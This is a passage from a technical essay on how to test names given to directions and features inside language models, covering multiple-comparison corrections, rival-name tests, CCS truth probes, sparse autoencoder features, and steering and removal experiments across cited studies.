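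Psychologists argued about this long before language models existed. They used factor analysis, a method related to PCA that explains the correlations between tests with a few unobserved factors. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone rotated the factors and interpreted them as several separate abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability. Rotated factors fit the same correlations equally well, so psychologists couldn't tell from the test scores alone which description was right. Critics also objected to reification, or treating a factor as a real thing in people's heads because it has a name.

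### The best of a hundred names

Researchers often have a long list of possible names. If they correlate a component with ratings on every scale in a survey and name it after the best match, the search can mislead them just as a search through layers can. The table shows the average size of the strongest correlation when all the scales are unrelated to the component and to each other.

| Possible names | 45 items | 161 items |
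|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

With 45 items, we should expect even a meaningless component to have a correlation of 0.4 with the best of 100 scales. To pass a 5% test that corrects for choosing the best of 100 names, the correlation would have to reach about 0.50. The correlation with valence in Gemma 2 27B is 0.72, well above this threshold, and Hollowell was looking for valence from the start.

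Real scales overlap, which makes the search effectively smaller but also makes it harder to choose between similar names. If "pleasant", "kind" and "good" all correlate with a component at about 0.7, chance differences between the items largely decide which correlation is highest. That correlation will also tend to be a little too high, because it was selected partly by chance.

A simple remedy is to choose the name on one half of the items and calculate its correlation with the component on the other half. If the component is meaningless, the best of 100 names will correlate with it at about 0.57 on 22 items, but that name's correlation on the other 23 items will average zero. The second correlation is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.2 for a meaningless component. Repeating the split many times adds no data, but it shows how often the same name is chosen. If "pleasant" is chosen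 in a third of the splits and "kind" in another third, the data don't support preferring one over the other.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used separate data in this way to name sparse autoencoder features. They generated all 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student" from 77 occupations and five verbs. The possible names were 159 combinations of a word and a grammatical role, such as "student as object". They gave each feature the name that fitted best on the 23,717 training sentences, then scored that name on 2,966 test sentences.

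The average AUROC ranged from 73% for the embedding model ModernBERT to 98% for the language model GPT-OSS-20B. When Zhang and McCoy instead trained autoencoders to have one feature for each combination, the average was at least 97% for every model.

The separate test set matters because each occupation is the subject of only about 38 test sentences. If Zhang and McCoy had chosen the names on the test set, a meaningless feature could have scored about 62%, because it would have been given whichever of the 159 names happened to fit best. With names chosen on the training set, such a feature would average 50%.

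But splitting the data can't help if the right name isn't on the list. For example, a feature might be active whenever a sentence mentions a doctor, whether as subject or object, while the best names on the list are "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object". Only one in 77 of the sentences without a doctor as subject has one as object, so the feature would still score 99.4% for "doctor as subject" on new sentences, even though that name is too narrow. To detect the error, we would have to add "doctor in any role" to the list or look only at sentences that mention a doctor.

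The same limit applies to image models, where researchers often name features automatically. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) found directions in vision networks without labels and named each one with Network Dissection. It compares the image regions where a direction is active with regions that people have annotated, and picks the best match. A direction for something nobody annotated will therefore get a poor name or none, and Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that limited annotations may bias the results against directions found without labels.

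We can test a name with a different kind of measurement as well as with new data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) names features in two small Pythia language models after the token that tends to come next. If "of" follows more than four times as often as usual when a feature is active, "of" becomes a candidate name. None of 16 fake features, such as random directions, met this threshold. The researchers then removed each of the most strongly associated features from the hidden states on separate text. If the name is right, this should worsen predictions of the named token more than other predictions.

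Of the names that passed the first test, the second test supported 45%, compared with 0.5% for control features with similar activity. The share ranged from 24% to 58% depending on the model and layer. So the names are far better than arbitrary ones, but slightly more than half failed the second test. Some of the names that failed may still be correct, because the model can make up for a missing feature if others carry the same information.

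### Testing a name against its rivals

To call a component "valence", we should also collect ratings of approval and politeness for the same words, and look up how common each word is. The component should match the valence ratings better than it matches any of these other measures. This is a stricter test of the name than a permutation test.

In an invented example, a component's scores for 45 words correlate at 0.72 with valence ratings and at 0.65 with approval ratings, and the two sets of ratings correlate with each other at 0.85. The difference between 0.72 and 0.65 is too weak as evidence to justify choosing the name "valence" over "approval", because Williams' test, a standard way to compare two correlations with the same variable, gives a $p$ of about 0.24. With the same correlations, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only with about 120 words or more.

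When a component could be named either "pleasantness" or "approval", choosing words that separate the two helps more than adding words at random. People approve of most pleasant things, so most words don't help decide between the names. But many people approve of vaccination without enjoying it, and enjoy gossip without approving of it. If "gossip" scores higher than "vaccination" on the component, and similar pairs show the same pattern, the component probably tracks pleasantness.

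The comparison also has to correct both correlations for the reliability of the ratings. Suppose perfectly reliable ratings of valence and politeness would both correlate with the component at 0.75. If the real valence ratings have a reliability of 0.96 and the politeness ratings 0.6, we would expect correlations of 0.73 and 0.58. Without the correction, valence would seem the better name only because people agree more about it.

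### What one name adds to another

Partial correlation measures how closely scores and valence match once we remove what a straight-line fit on approval can predict of each. With $s$ for the score, $v$ for valence and $a$ for approval, it is

$$r_{sv\cdot a} = \frac{r_{sv} - r_{sa}\,r_{va}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sa}^2)(1-r_{va}^2)}}$$

In the example with 45 words, the numerator is 0.72 − 0.65 × 0.85 = 0.17 and the denominator is 0.40, so valence has a partial correlation of 0.42 after controlling for approval. Approval has a partial correlation of only 0.10 after controlling for valence. Valence therefore adds much more information beyond approval than approval adds beyond valence.

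We have to look at both partial correlations to tell whether valence is the better name, because valence and approval can both have one above zero. If the two each correlated with the score at 0.685, each would have a partial correlation of 0.27 given the other. The score would then track something they share plus a bit of each, and neither name would be better.

Noise in the rival's ratings causes a more serious problem. Suppose a direction tracks only approval. It correlates with perfectly measured approval at 0.8, and approval correlates with valence at 0.85. The direction therefore correlates with valence at 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, entirely because of approval. If the approval ratings have a reliability of 0.7, they correlate with the direction at only 0.67, so valence looks like a slightly better name. The partial correlation between the direction and valence given approval is 0.39 instead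 of the correct value of zero, because controlling for noisy approval ratings doesn't remove all of approval's influence. The rival therefore needs ratings at least as good as those for the favoured name, or a correction for reliability before we calculate the partial correlation.

Conditional mutual information answers a similar question without assuming straight lines. It is the mutual information between score and valence among words with the same approval, averaged over the levels of approval:

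$$I(S;V\mid A) = \sum_a p(a)\, I(S;V\mid A=a) = H(V\mid A) - H(V\mid S,A)$$

Suppose we sort 200 words by approval, pleasantness and score.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, pleasant | 64 | 16 |
| Approved, unpleasant | 16 | 4 |
| Disapproved, pleasant | 4 | 16 |
| Disapproved, unpleasant | 16 | 64 |

If we ignore approval, 68 of the 100 pleasant words have a high score, compared with 32 of the 100 unpleasant ones. The mutual information between score and pleasantness is $1 - H(0.32)$, or 0.10 bits. But 80% of approved words and 20% of disapproved words have a high score, whether they are pleasant or not. Within each level of approval, the score therefore gives no information about pleasantness, and the conditional mutual information is zero.

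The mutual information between the component's score and approval is 0.28 bits, of which 0.18 bits remain once we know pleasantness. Pleasantness shares only 0.10 bits with the score and adds nothing once we know approval, so "approval" is clearly the better name. The figures are consistent, because the score's total information about both labels is the same in whichever order we add them: 0.28 + 0 = 0.10 + 0.18.

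High conditional mutual information can be misleading by itself. If a score is high exactly when pleasantness and approval agree, and all four combinations are equally common, the score has no mutual information with either label. But once we know one label, the score determines the other, so the conditional mutual information is one bit. "Agreement between pleasantness and approval" would be a good name for this component, and "valence" would be wrong.

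Conditional mutual information also needs more data, because we estimate mutual information separately at each level of the rival. With 45 words and three bins each for score and valence, splitting the words into three levels of approval triples the bias of the plug-in estimate, from 0.06 to 0.19 bits. Partial correlation, with a plot to check for curved relationships, is usually more practical for small sets of ratings.

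### A rating that follows the wrong probe

Ratings can also be given the wrong name. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared probes with language models' ratings of their own states rather than human ratings. They built difference-of-means probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models by instructing each model to act out opposite states, such as happy and sad or interested and bored. After every turn of 100 conversations, they asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9, and did the same for the other three states.

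The probes did well when Martorell and Bianchi tested them without the ratings. For example, they told the models to respond in the happiest or saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and scored the responses with the probes. Responses meant to be at the high end of the scale scored higher in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31.

They then checked which probe each rating was most strongly associated with, using the hidden state at the start of the model's answer. It was the rating's own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, close to the 8 expected by chance. The wellbeing rating matched its own probe in five of the eight models, while the ratings for the other three concepts did so in four of 24 combinations. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating rose by 0.77 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase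 in the interest probe, but by only 0.10 for the wellbeing probe. Anyone who tested only the interest probe against this rating might have named that probe "wellbeing".

The names weren't entirely arbitrary, because ratings matched their own concept's probe somewhat better than in a control that shuffled the probes among the concepts ($p = 0.013$). Overlap between the probes doesn't explain the mismatch, because the cosines between their directions (median size 0.26) accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how closely ratings matched other concepts' probes.

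Asking for a rating also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their values at the same position in the ordinary conversation. A question about the length of the last response shifted them just as far. Where ratings had a significant positive association with their own probe, probe scores taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 2.0% for scores taken before it. A match found at the answer may therefore be weak evidence about the state the question was supposed to measure.

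### Wellbeing or pleasantness?

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model's first principal component could measure human wellbeing. It uses the utilitarianism part of the ETHICS dataset, about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. In one pair, somebody eats either an apple or a Tide pod (a laundry detergent capsule) because it looks tasty. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for a typical person in the United States.

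Freire and colleagues ran PCA on the scenarios' embeddings and used the labels only to find which end of the component was positive and to set a threshold. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the first component picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of test pairs. BERT-large reached 74.6% after training on all the labels. The 73.9% is the best result from up to 140 combinations of model, prompt and way of comparing scenarios. But with about 5,000 test pairs, the best of 140 meaningless components would reach about 52%, so the component clearly tracks something in the rankings.

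It is less clear how far this supports the name "wellbeing". Freire and colleagues concede that the dataset provides a kind of supervision, since its builders chose scenarios to isolate one concept. PCA is more likely to find pleasantness in these scenarios, as in stories written about emotions, than in ordinary text.

The labels also cover a narrower concept than wellbeing. The workers judged pleasantness, and four of the five prompts ask how pleasant a scenario is or which one is better. Going to the dentist, for example, is unpleasant but good for you. Freire and colleagues say that the dataset may not capture long-term effects and reflects mostly American judgements. They couldn't test whether "wellbeing" or "pleasantness" was the better name, because the dataset has only one set of labels. "Pleasantness" is the safer name until someone tests scenarios where the two differ.

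A classifier on the first 300 components reached 81.8%, so a good deal of the information about pleasantness lies outside the first component.

### Do "truth" probes track truth?

A second disputed name comes from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find what a language model believes without using labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, describe how it works. Take a statement such as "Cats are mammals" and make two versions, one followed by "Yes" and one by "No". A linear probe turns the hidden state of each version into a number between 0 and 1, which we can write as $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

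$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min\left(p^+, p^-\right)^2$$

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its denial should. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

Farquhar and colleagues criticised the method's reliability in 2023. One reason to doubt it is that the formula has no term for truth. A probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" after every statement about an animal, and do the opposite after every other statement. Both terms would be zero for every pair, so the probe would have a perfect score, but it would be sorting statements by whether they are about animals. A probe for any other property that divides the statements in two could score just as well.

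Defenders of CCS can reply that a linear probe can only find what the hidden states make available. Representing that "Yes" is odd after a false statement would help a model predict text, but there is no obvious use for representing a combination of "Yes" and animals. The probe is therefore unlikely to be tracking that combination, but other alternatives to truth are harder to dismiss. It could track what most people believe, what the writer of the text would say, or what sounds acceptable. These all affect which answer is likely to come next, and they usually agree with the truth.

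Some evidence also suggests that CCS's special formula adds little. Freire and colleagues chose PCA on pairs of texts over CCS because earlier work had found that PCA performs about as well. If so, the "truth" direction may be just the main way in which the "Yes" and "No" versions differ, and it would have the same naming problem as any other component.

Sadiekh and colleagues tried to make the test stricter. They applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models and checked whether the probe's answers were consistent. If a model agrees with one statement, it should reject the opposite one. Their Contradiction Index measures the failures:

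$$\mathrm{CI} = p^+_{\text{safe}}\,p^+_{\text{harm}} + p^-_{\text{safe}}\,p^-_{\text{harm}}$$

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.92 after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, and the values for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1 in each case, the index is 0.20. If it gives "Yes" high values after both statements, 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77. A probe that always gives 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

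Some pairs differ only by the word "not". As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced it with the meaningless string "ttt", and the scores got worse in models that had separated the original pairs well. This makes it unlikely that their probes respond to just any extra word. But a probe that only detects "not" would also do worse when the word disappears. Such a probe is less likely to separate the other set of pairs, in which the safe statement has its own wording.

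Consistency still doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. The harmful statements are mostly insulting stereotypes, so a probe that tracked politeness or social approval would also classify the safe statement as true and the harmful one as false, and get a low Contradiction Index. Testing the name "truth" requires statements whose truth doesn't match their politeness or social approval, such as unpleasant truths (for example, "Most new restaurants fail", if that is true) and flattering falsehoods.

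### One concept, several features

So far we have looked for one name for each component, but a concept may also correspond to several components, and sparse autoencoders often split concepts this way. Suppose 20 of 100 bird pictures show a striped belly. One feature is active on ten of these and on no other pictures. Another is active on eight of the remaining ten and on two pictures without a striped belly.

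A common measure of the match is the F1 score, which combines precision (of the pictures that activate the feature, the share that show the concept) and recall (of the pictures that show the concept, the share that activate the feature). It is 0.67 for the first feature and 0.53 for the second. If we count the concept as present when either feature is active, we find 18 of the 20 striped bellies with two false alarms, and the F1 score rises to 0.90.

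Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, automated this for vision models. Their method picks the feature that best matches a concept, sets aside the images that feature covers, then picks the feature that best matches the rest. It repeats this until adding another feature no longer improves the F1 score. The resulting groups of features consistently matched human annotations better than single features did.

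Part of that advantage could come from having more combinations to choose from, which is the same problem as picking the best of 100 names. Larger autoencoders also have more features to search. Klotz and colleagues therefore ran the same matching on an autoencoder with random weights and subtracted its score. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, for example by changing a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should.

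Larger autoencoders matched the annotations better, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably to the edited images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. The annotation test alone would have favoured the largest autoencoders.

Appapogu and colleagues also chose groups of features in language models by how well their activity correlates with labels for concepts such as animals or countries. Because the labels helped determine which groups were chosen, a fair score has to come from items that weren't used to choose them.

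A concept can also have different directions at different layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts through 29 language models. He split the layers into stretches, each surrounding a peak in how well the direction separates the texts, and compared the directions at the start and end of the main stretch. Their average cosine was 0.285, far below 0.97, the limit he measured for noise in the method. A name tested at one layer therefore needs another test before we use it for a direction at another layer.

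### Do the texts contain the named concept?

A direction derived from pairs of texts is usually named after whatever the researcher meant the pairs to show. Each pair should have one text that expresses a concept and one that doesn't. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) reports a study in which 31 raters checked such pairs, giving 540 usable ratings, and only 66% of the rated pairs were clean.

Most of the problems were in a few concepts. For 14 of the 17, at least 76% of the ratings or pairs passed, but for "moral valence" none of the ten pairs did. Each pair contrasted moral with immoral behaviour, so both texts were about morality. The resulting direction runs from bad to good, but the researchers wanted one that runs from no moral content to a lot of it.

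No automatic test of separation would have found this mistake, because only the direction's name is wrong. A probe can separate moral from immoral texts perfectly, the resulting direction is stable, and removing it affects the model. Ratings of how moral each text is would even confirm the wrong name, but ratings of how much each text is about morality would not.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compares three names for "moral" features in 14 models: moral content, normative judgement (saying what someone should do, for moral or other reasons) and cue words. Because the names are so similar, the researchers had people check the pairs, without language models as raters or helpers. Each annotator rated 225 pairs after reading nine worked examples, including pairs with more than one kind of standard.

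One group of pairs was about prudence, meaning what is wise for the person concerned. The first round confirmed only eight of these, two fewer than the plan required. The researchers then had people rate 17 spare pairs, kept 14 and confirmed seven of those as prudential. In both rounds, every rejected pair failed because the ratings didn't match the researchers' label for the kind of standard involved. A classifier trained on those labels would have learned to make the same errors.

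## Does the model use a direction that matches the ratings?

Scores along a direction can match human ratings even if the model's output doesn't depend on that direction. Suppose that in the original four-sentence example, the model's later layers use only the first number in each hidden state. The second number is 1, 2, −2 and −1 for the four sentences, so it correlates with the pleasantness ratings at 0.80. But we could replace it with any other number without changing the model's output.

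This could easily happen in a real model, because pleasant texts differ from unpleasant ones in many ways. A correlation can't show which of these differences affect the output. To find out, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs.

### Steering and removal

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. If $v$ controls pleasantness, a positive $\alpha$ should make the model's text more pleasant and a negative one less pleasant.

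Removal subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

Every text then has a score of zero, and the parts of the hidden state at right angles to the direction stay the same. If the model relies on the direction, its output should depend less on how pleasant a text is.

Steering along a direction and removing it can give different results. Steering may work well while removal has no effect, because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Strong steering may also work along a direction in which the hidden states of ordinary texts hardly differ, so the model would rarely use that direction in practice.

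Steering always raises the direction's score by exactly $\alpha$, so we can't use that score to judge whether steering worked. *RAPTOR* (2026) counts steering as a success when the probe's own probability reaches a target, and reports near-perfect success. That result shows the steering was strong enough to reach the target, but not that it changed the model's text.

A large push in any direction can disturb a model, so researchers compare the effect with that of random directions of equal length. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction that, in every test, stopped Gemma 2 2B from wrapping its JSON output in code fences. None of 100 random directions did this ($p = 1/101$), and neither did any of ten directions made from unrelated pairs of tokens.

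Directions for unrelated concepts are a stricter control than random directions. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found that the output of each of four language models is sensitive to only about 23 to 47 effective directions at a time, roughly 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. A random direction mostly misses these, so a direction for any other concept may affect the output much more.

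Researchers also need to measure off-target change. A push might make text more pleasant but also incoherent, or shift related concepts, as when moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made it kinder. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a 2026 study of language models' failures on medical tasks, found that removing a concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A more general measure is how much the intervention changes next-token predictions on neutral text:

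$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_t p_0(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(t\mid x)}{p_1(t\mid x)}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of token $t$ after neutral text $x$ without and with the intervention, averaged over $N$ texts. If we compare two directions at the same $K$, neither can win just by disturbing the model more.

### Three tests of the same directions

In an early comparison from 2023, researchers tested directions in Llama-2-7b-chat with classification, steering and removal. Like Freire and colleagues, they used the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of scenarios ranked by pleasantness. They put each scenario in a prompt about how much happiness it contained. They found the directions using half of about 13,700 training pairs and tested them on about 4,800 new pairs.

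A direction classified a pair correctly if it gave the more pleasant scenario the higher score. In later layers, logistic regression was right about 83% of the time. "Love minus Hate", the difference between the hidden states for those two words, was right about 78% of the time, and constructing it required no scenarios. Random directions were right about 60% of the time. They probably beat 50% partly because each direction's sign was set to favour the more pleasant scenarios, but the result also suggests that information about pleasantness is spread over many directions.

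In the steering test, the model continued 500 unfinished scenarios twice, steered once toward positive sentiment and once toward negative, and a separate sentiment classifier compared the results. Most methods gave directions that steered the text successfully, especially in the middle layers, and the text stayed about as fluent as before unless the steering was applied at layer 0. But logistic regression, which was the best method for classification, steered clearly worse than the other methods in later layers.

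In the third test, the researchers removed each direction and trained a new classifier on the other half of the training pairs. Only the difference of means and PCA on the differences between paired scenarios did well. Removing the logistic regression direction or "Love minus Hate" made no visible difference to the new classifier. Across the three tests, logistic regression did best on the first and poorly on the other two, while "Love minus Hate" did well on the first two but not the third.

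The removal test favours the difference of means. Removing that direction makes the class averages equal, as residualising did in the reasoning study, so a linear classifier can do no better than guess on the data used to define the direction. This version of the test also measures only what information remains in the hidden states. Steering was the only one of the three tests that measured changes in the model's output.

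### Truth directions with similar accuracy

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and had them answer TRUE or FALSE. They tried to change the answers by steering at the end of each statement, using directions from other texts, including true and false statements about which country a city is in.

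They measured the effect with $D$, the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing to the false statements, and 1 means that the model called them true as confidently as it did genuine true ones. For true statements, the formula swaps "true" and "false". These are the results for the model with 13 billion parameters:

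| Training texts | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
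| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The three methods classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy, so nobody could have predicted these gaps from accuracy alone. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit, reproduced the difference-of-means effects for cities with negations to within 0.03. The gap between logistic regression and the difference of means was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. With directions from cities, the effects were 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means.

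The vectors in this comparison had different lengths, though. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the average false statement's score along that direction to the average true statement's score. A probe direction whose cosine with the difference of means is 0.3 is therefore added at only 30% of the length of the difference of means. This may account for some of logistic regression's weaker effect in the smaller model.

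### Detection and steering across 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote texts with each concept, so the labels aren't human ratings. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers chose the strength of the push on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

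| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The linear probe detected concepts far better than PCA but steered the model no better. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but not steering. Asking for the concept in a prompt steered it much better than any direction.

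*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking of autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines. Prompting's lead has held up better. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains steering vectors directly and still finds a gap between them and prompting.

### Why the best reader may not be the best push

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. Pleasantness adds to the first, and sentence length adds equally to both. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels length and leaves pleasantness, so the best probe points along (0.71, −0.71). But when a sentence becomes more pleasant, its hidden state moves along (1, 0), which is also the difference of means if pleasant and unpleasant sentences have the same average length. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which might change what the model does with length.

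Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

$$v_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how hidden states vary within each class. With a small $\lambda$, the formula corrects for variation such as length, and with a very large $\lambda$ it gives the difference of means. They compared all the directions at the same $K$, so a shorter push can't explain their result, though it might explain the result of the 2023 truth experiment.

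For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was always closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the difference of means had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means itself, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

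Shafran and Geva explain steering failures by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. The change in the total probability of words that express the concept is approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where $Jv$ is how much the push raises or lowers each token before the model converts its outputs to probabilities, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

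The first factor is large if the push changes the output at all, and the third is large if the push favours the right words. The second factor depends only on the context. If the concept's words have total probability $q$, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is a half and 0.01 when $q$ is 1 in 10,000. Across 50 concepts, a low second factor reduced the effect of steering by 95%. A direction for grief may therefore fail to steer a recipe simply because words about grief are unlikely there.

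Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Many directions evidently fit the labels almost equally well, and training on the labels alone doesn't favour the ones the model uses.

### When an intervention fails

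Even when a probe separates two classes perfectly, steering can have the opposite of the expected effect. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states separate questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. But when Galeone and colleagues steered along the difference of means between the two, the model refused less often and made up more answers. Removing another direction that separates the two kinds of question hardly changed the model's prediction for Norlandia.

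They conclude that detecting a fake entity and acting on that detection are separate. The steering result supports this, but the removal result is weaker evidence because removing one of the two directions leaves most of the other in place. The cosine between them is only 0.11, and each separates the questions almost perfectly.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) includes a better control for testing removal. In 25 prompts where Minerva-7B suppressed the correct answer, removing a probe's direction never restored it, while removing a direction for the false answer restored it 11 times. So the method could change the output, but the probe's direction was the wrong one to remove. Without such a comparison, a null result may only reflect a weak test, as it may in the reasoning study, which used 15 or fewer tasks.

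*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between classification and steering in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some directions classified statements well across several kinds of truth, from logic to fiction. Steering along one of these general directions made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made it better.

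### Does a name need causal evidence?

Some researchers think a direction should be named after a concept only if the model uses it, because a name like "valence direction" sounds like a claim about how the model works. *Steering LLMs?* takes this view of autoencoder features and treats successful steering as confirmation of a feature's label. Others require only that the direction carry the information. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what they encode, whether or not they affect the output. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along probe directions corrected no hallucinations, but the probes could still flag answers to be handled another way, such as by declining to answer.

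I think the two standards suit different claims. Someone who uses a direction to sort customer reviews by pleasantness claims only that the scores rank new reviews roughly as people would. Agreement with ratings of similar reviews supports that claim, whether or not the model uses the direction. But agreement can't support the claim that the model writes a kinder reply because a message scores low on valence. To test that, researchers need to change the scores of real messages and check that the replies change in a way they don't when random and unrelated directions are used instead.

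Steering alone supports a narrower claim, that adding the direction changes the output in a certain way. This can happen even when scores along the direction don't match the ratings. In the four-sentence example, scores along (0.50, −0.87) have zero correlation with pleasantness. Adding this direction would still make the output more pleasant, because it raises the first number, which is the only one the later layers use. It would need twice the strength of (1, 0) to have the same effect.

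For example, the direction in the last row of the truth table came from likely and unlikely text with no factual claims, but it still moved false statements 70% of the way to true. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so steering couldn't show which of the two the direction represents. Probes trained on the same likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more general form of this problem. In two models and for five traits, many different vectors changed behaviour in the same way, so behaviour alone can't show which of them represents the trait.

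Steering experiments therefore also need to compare alternative names for the direction, using outputs that should change differently depending on which name is right. For a supposed valence direction, we could ask the model about vaccination and gossip while steering, then have people rate how much enjoyment and approval its answers express. If steering makes the model more approving of vaccination but no keener on gossip, "approval" is probably the better name.
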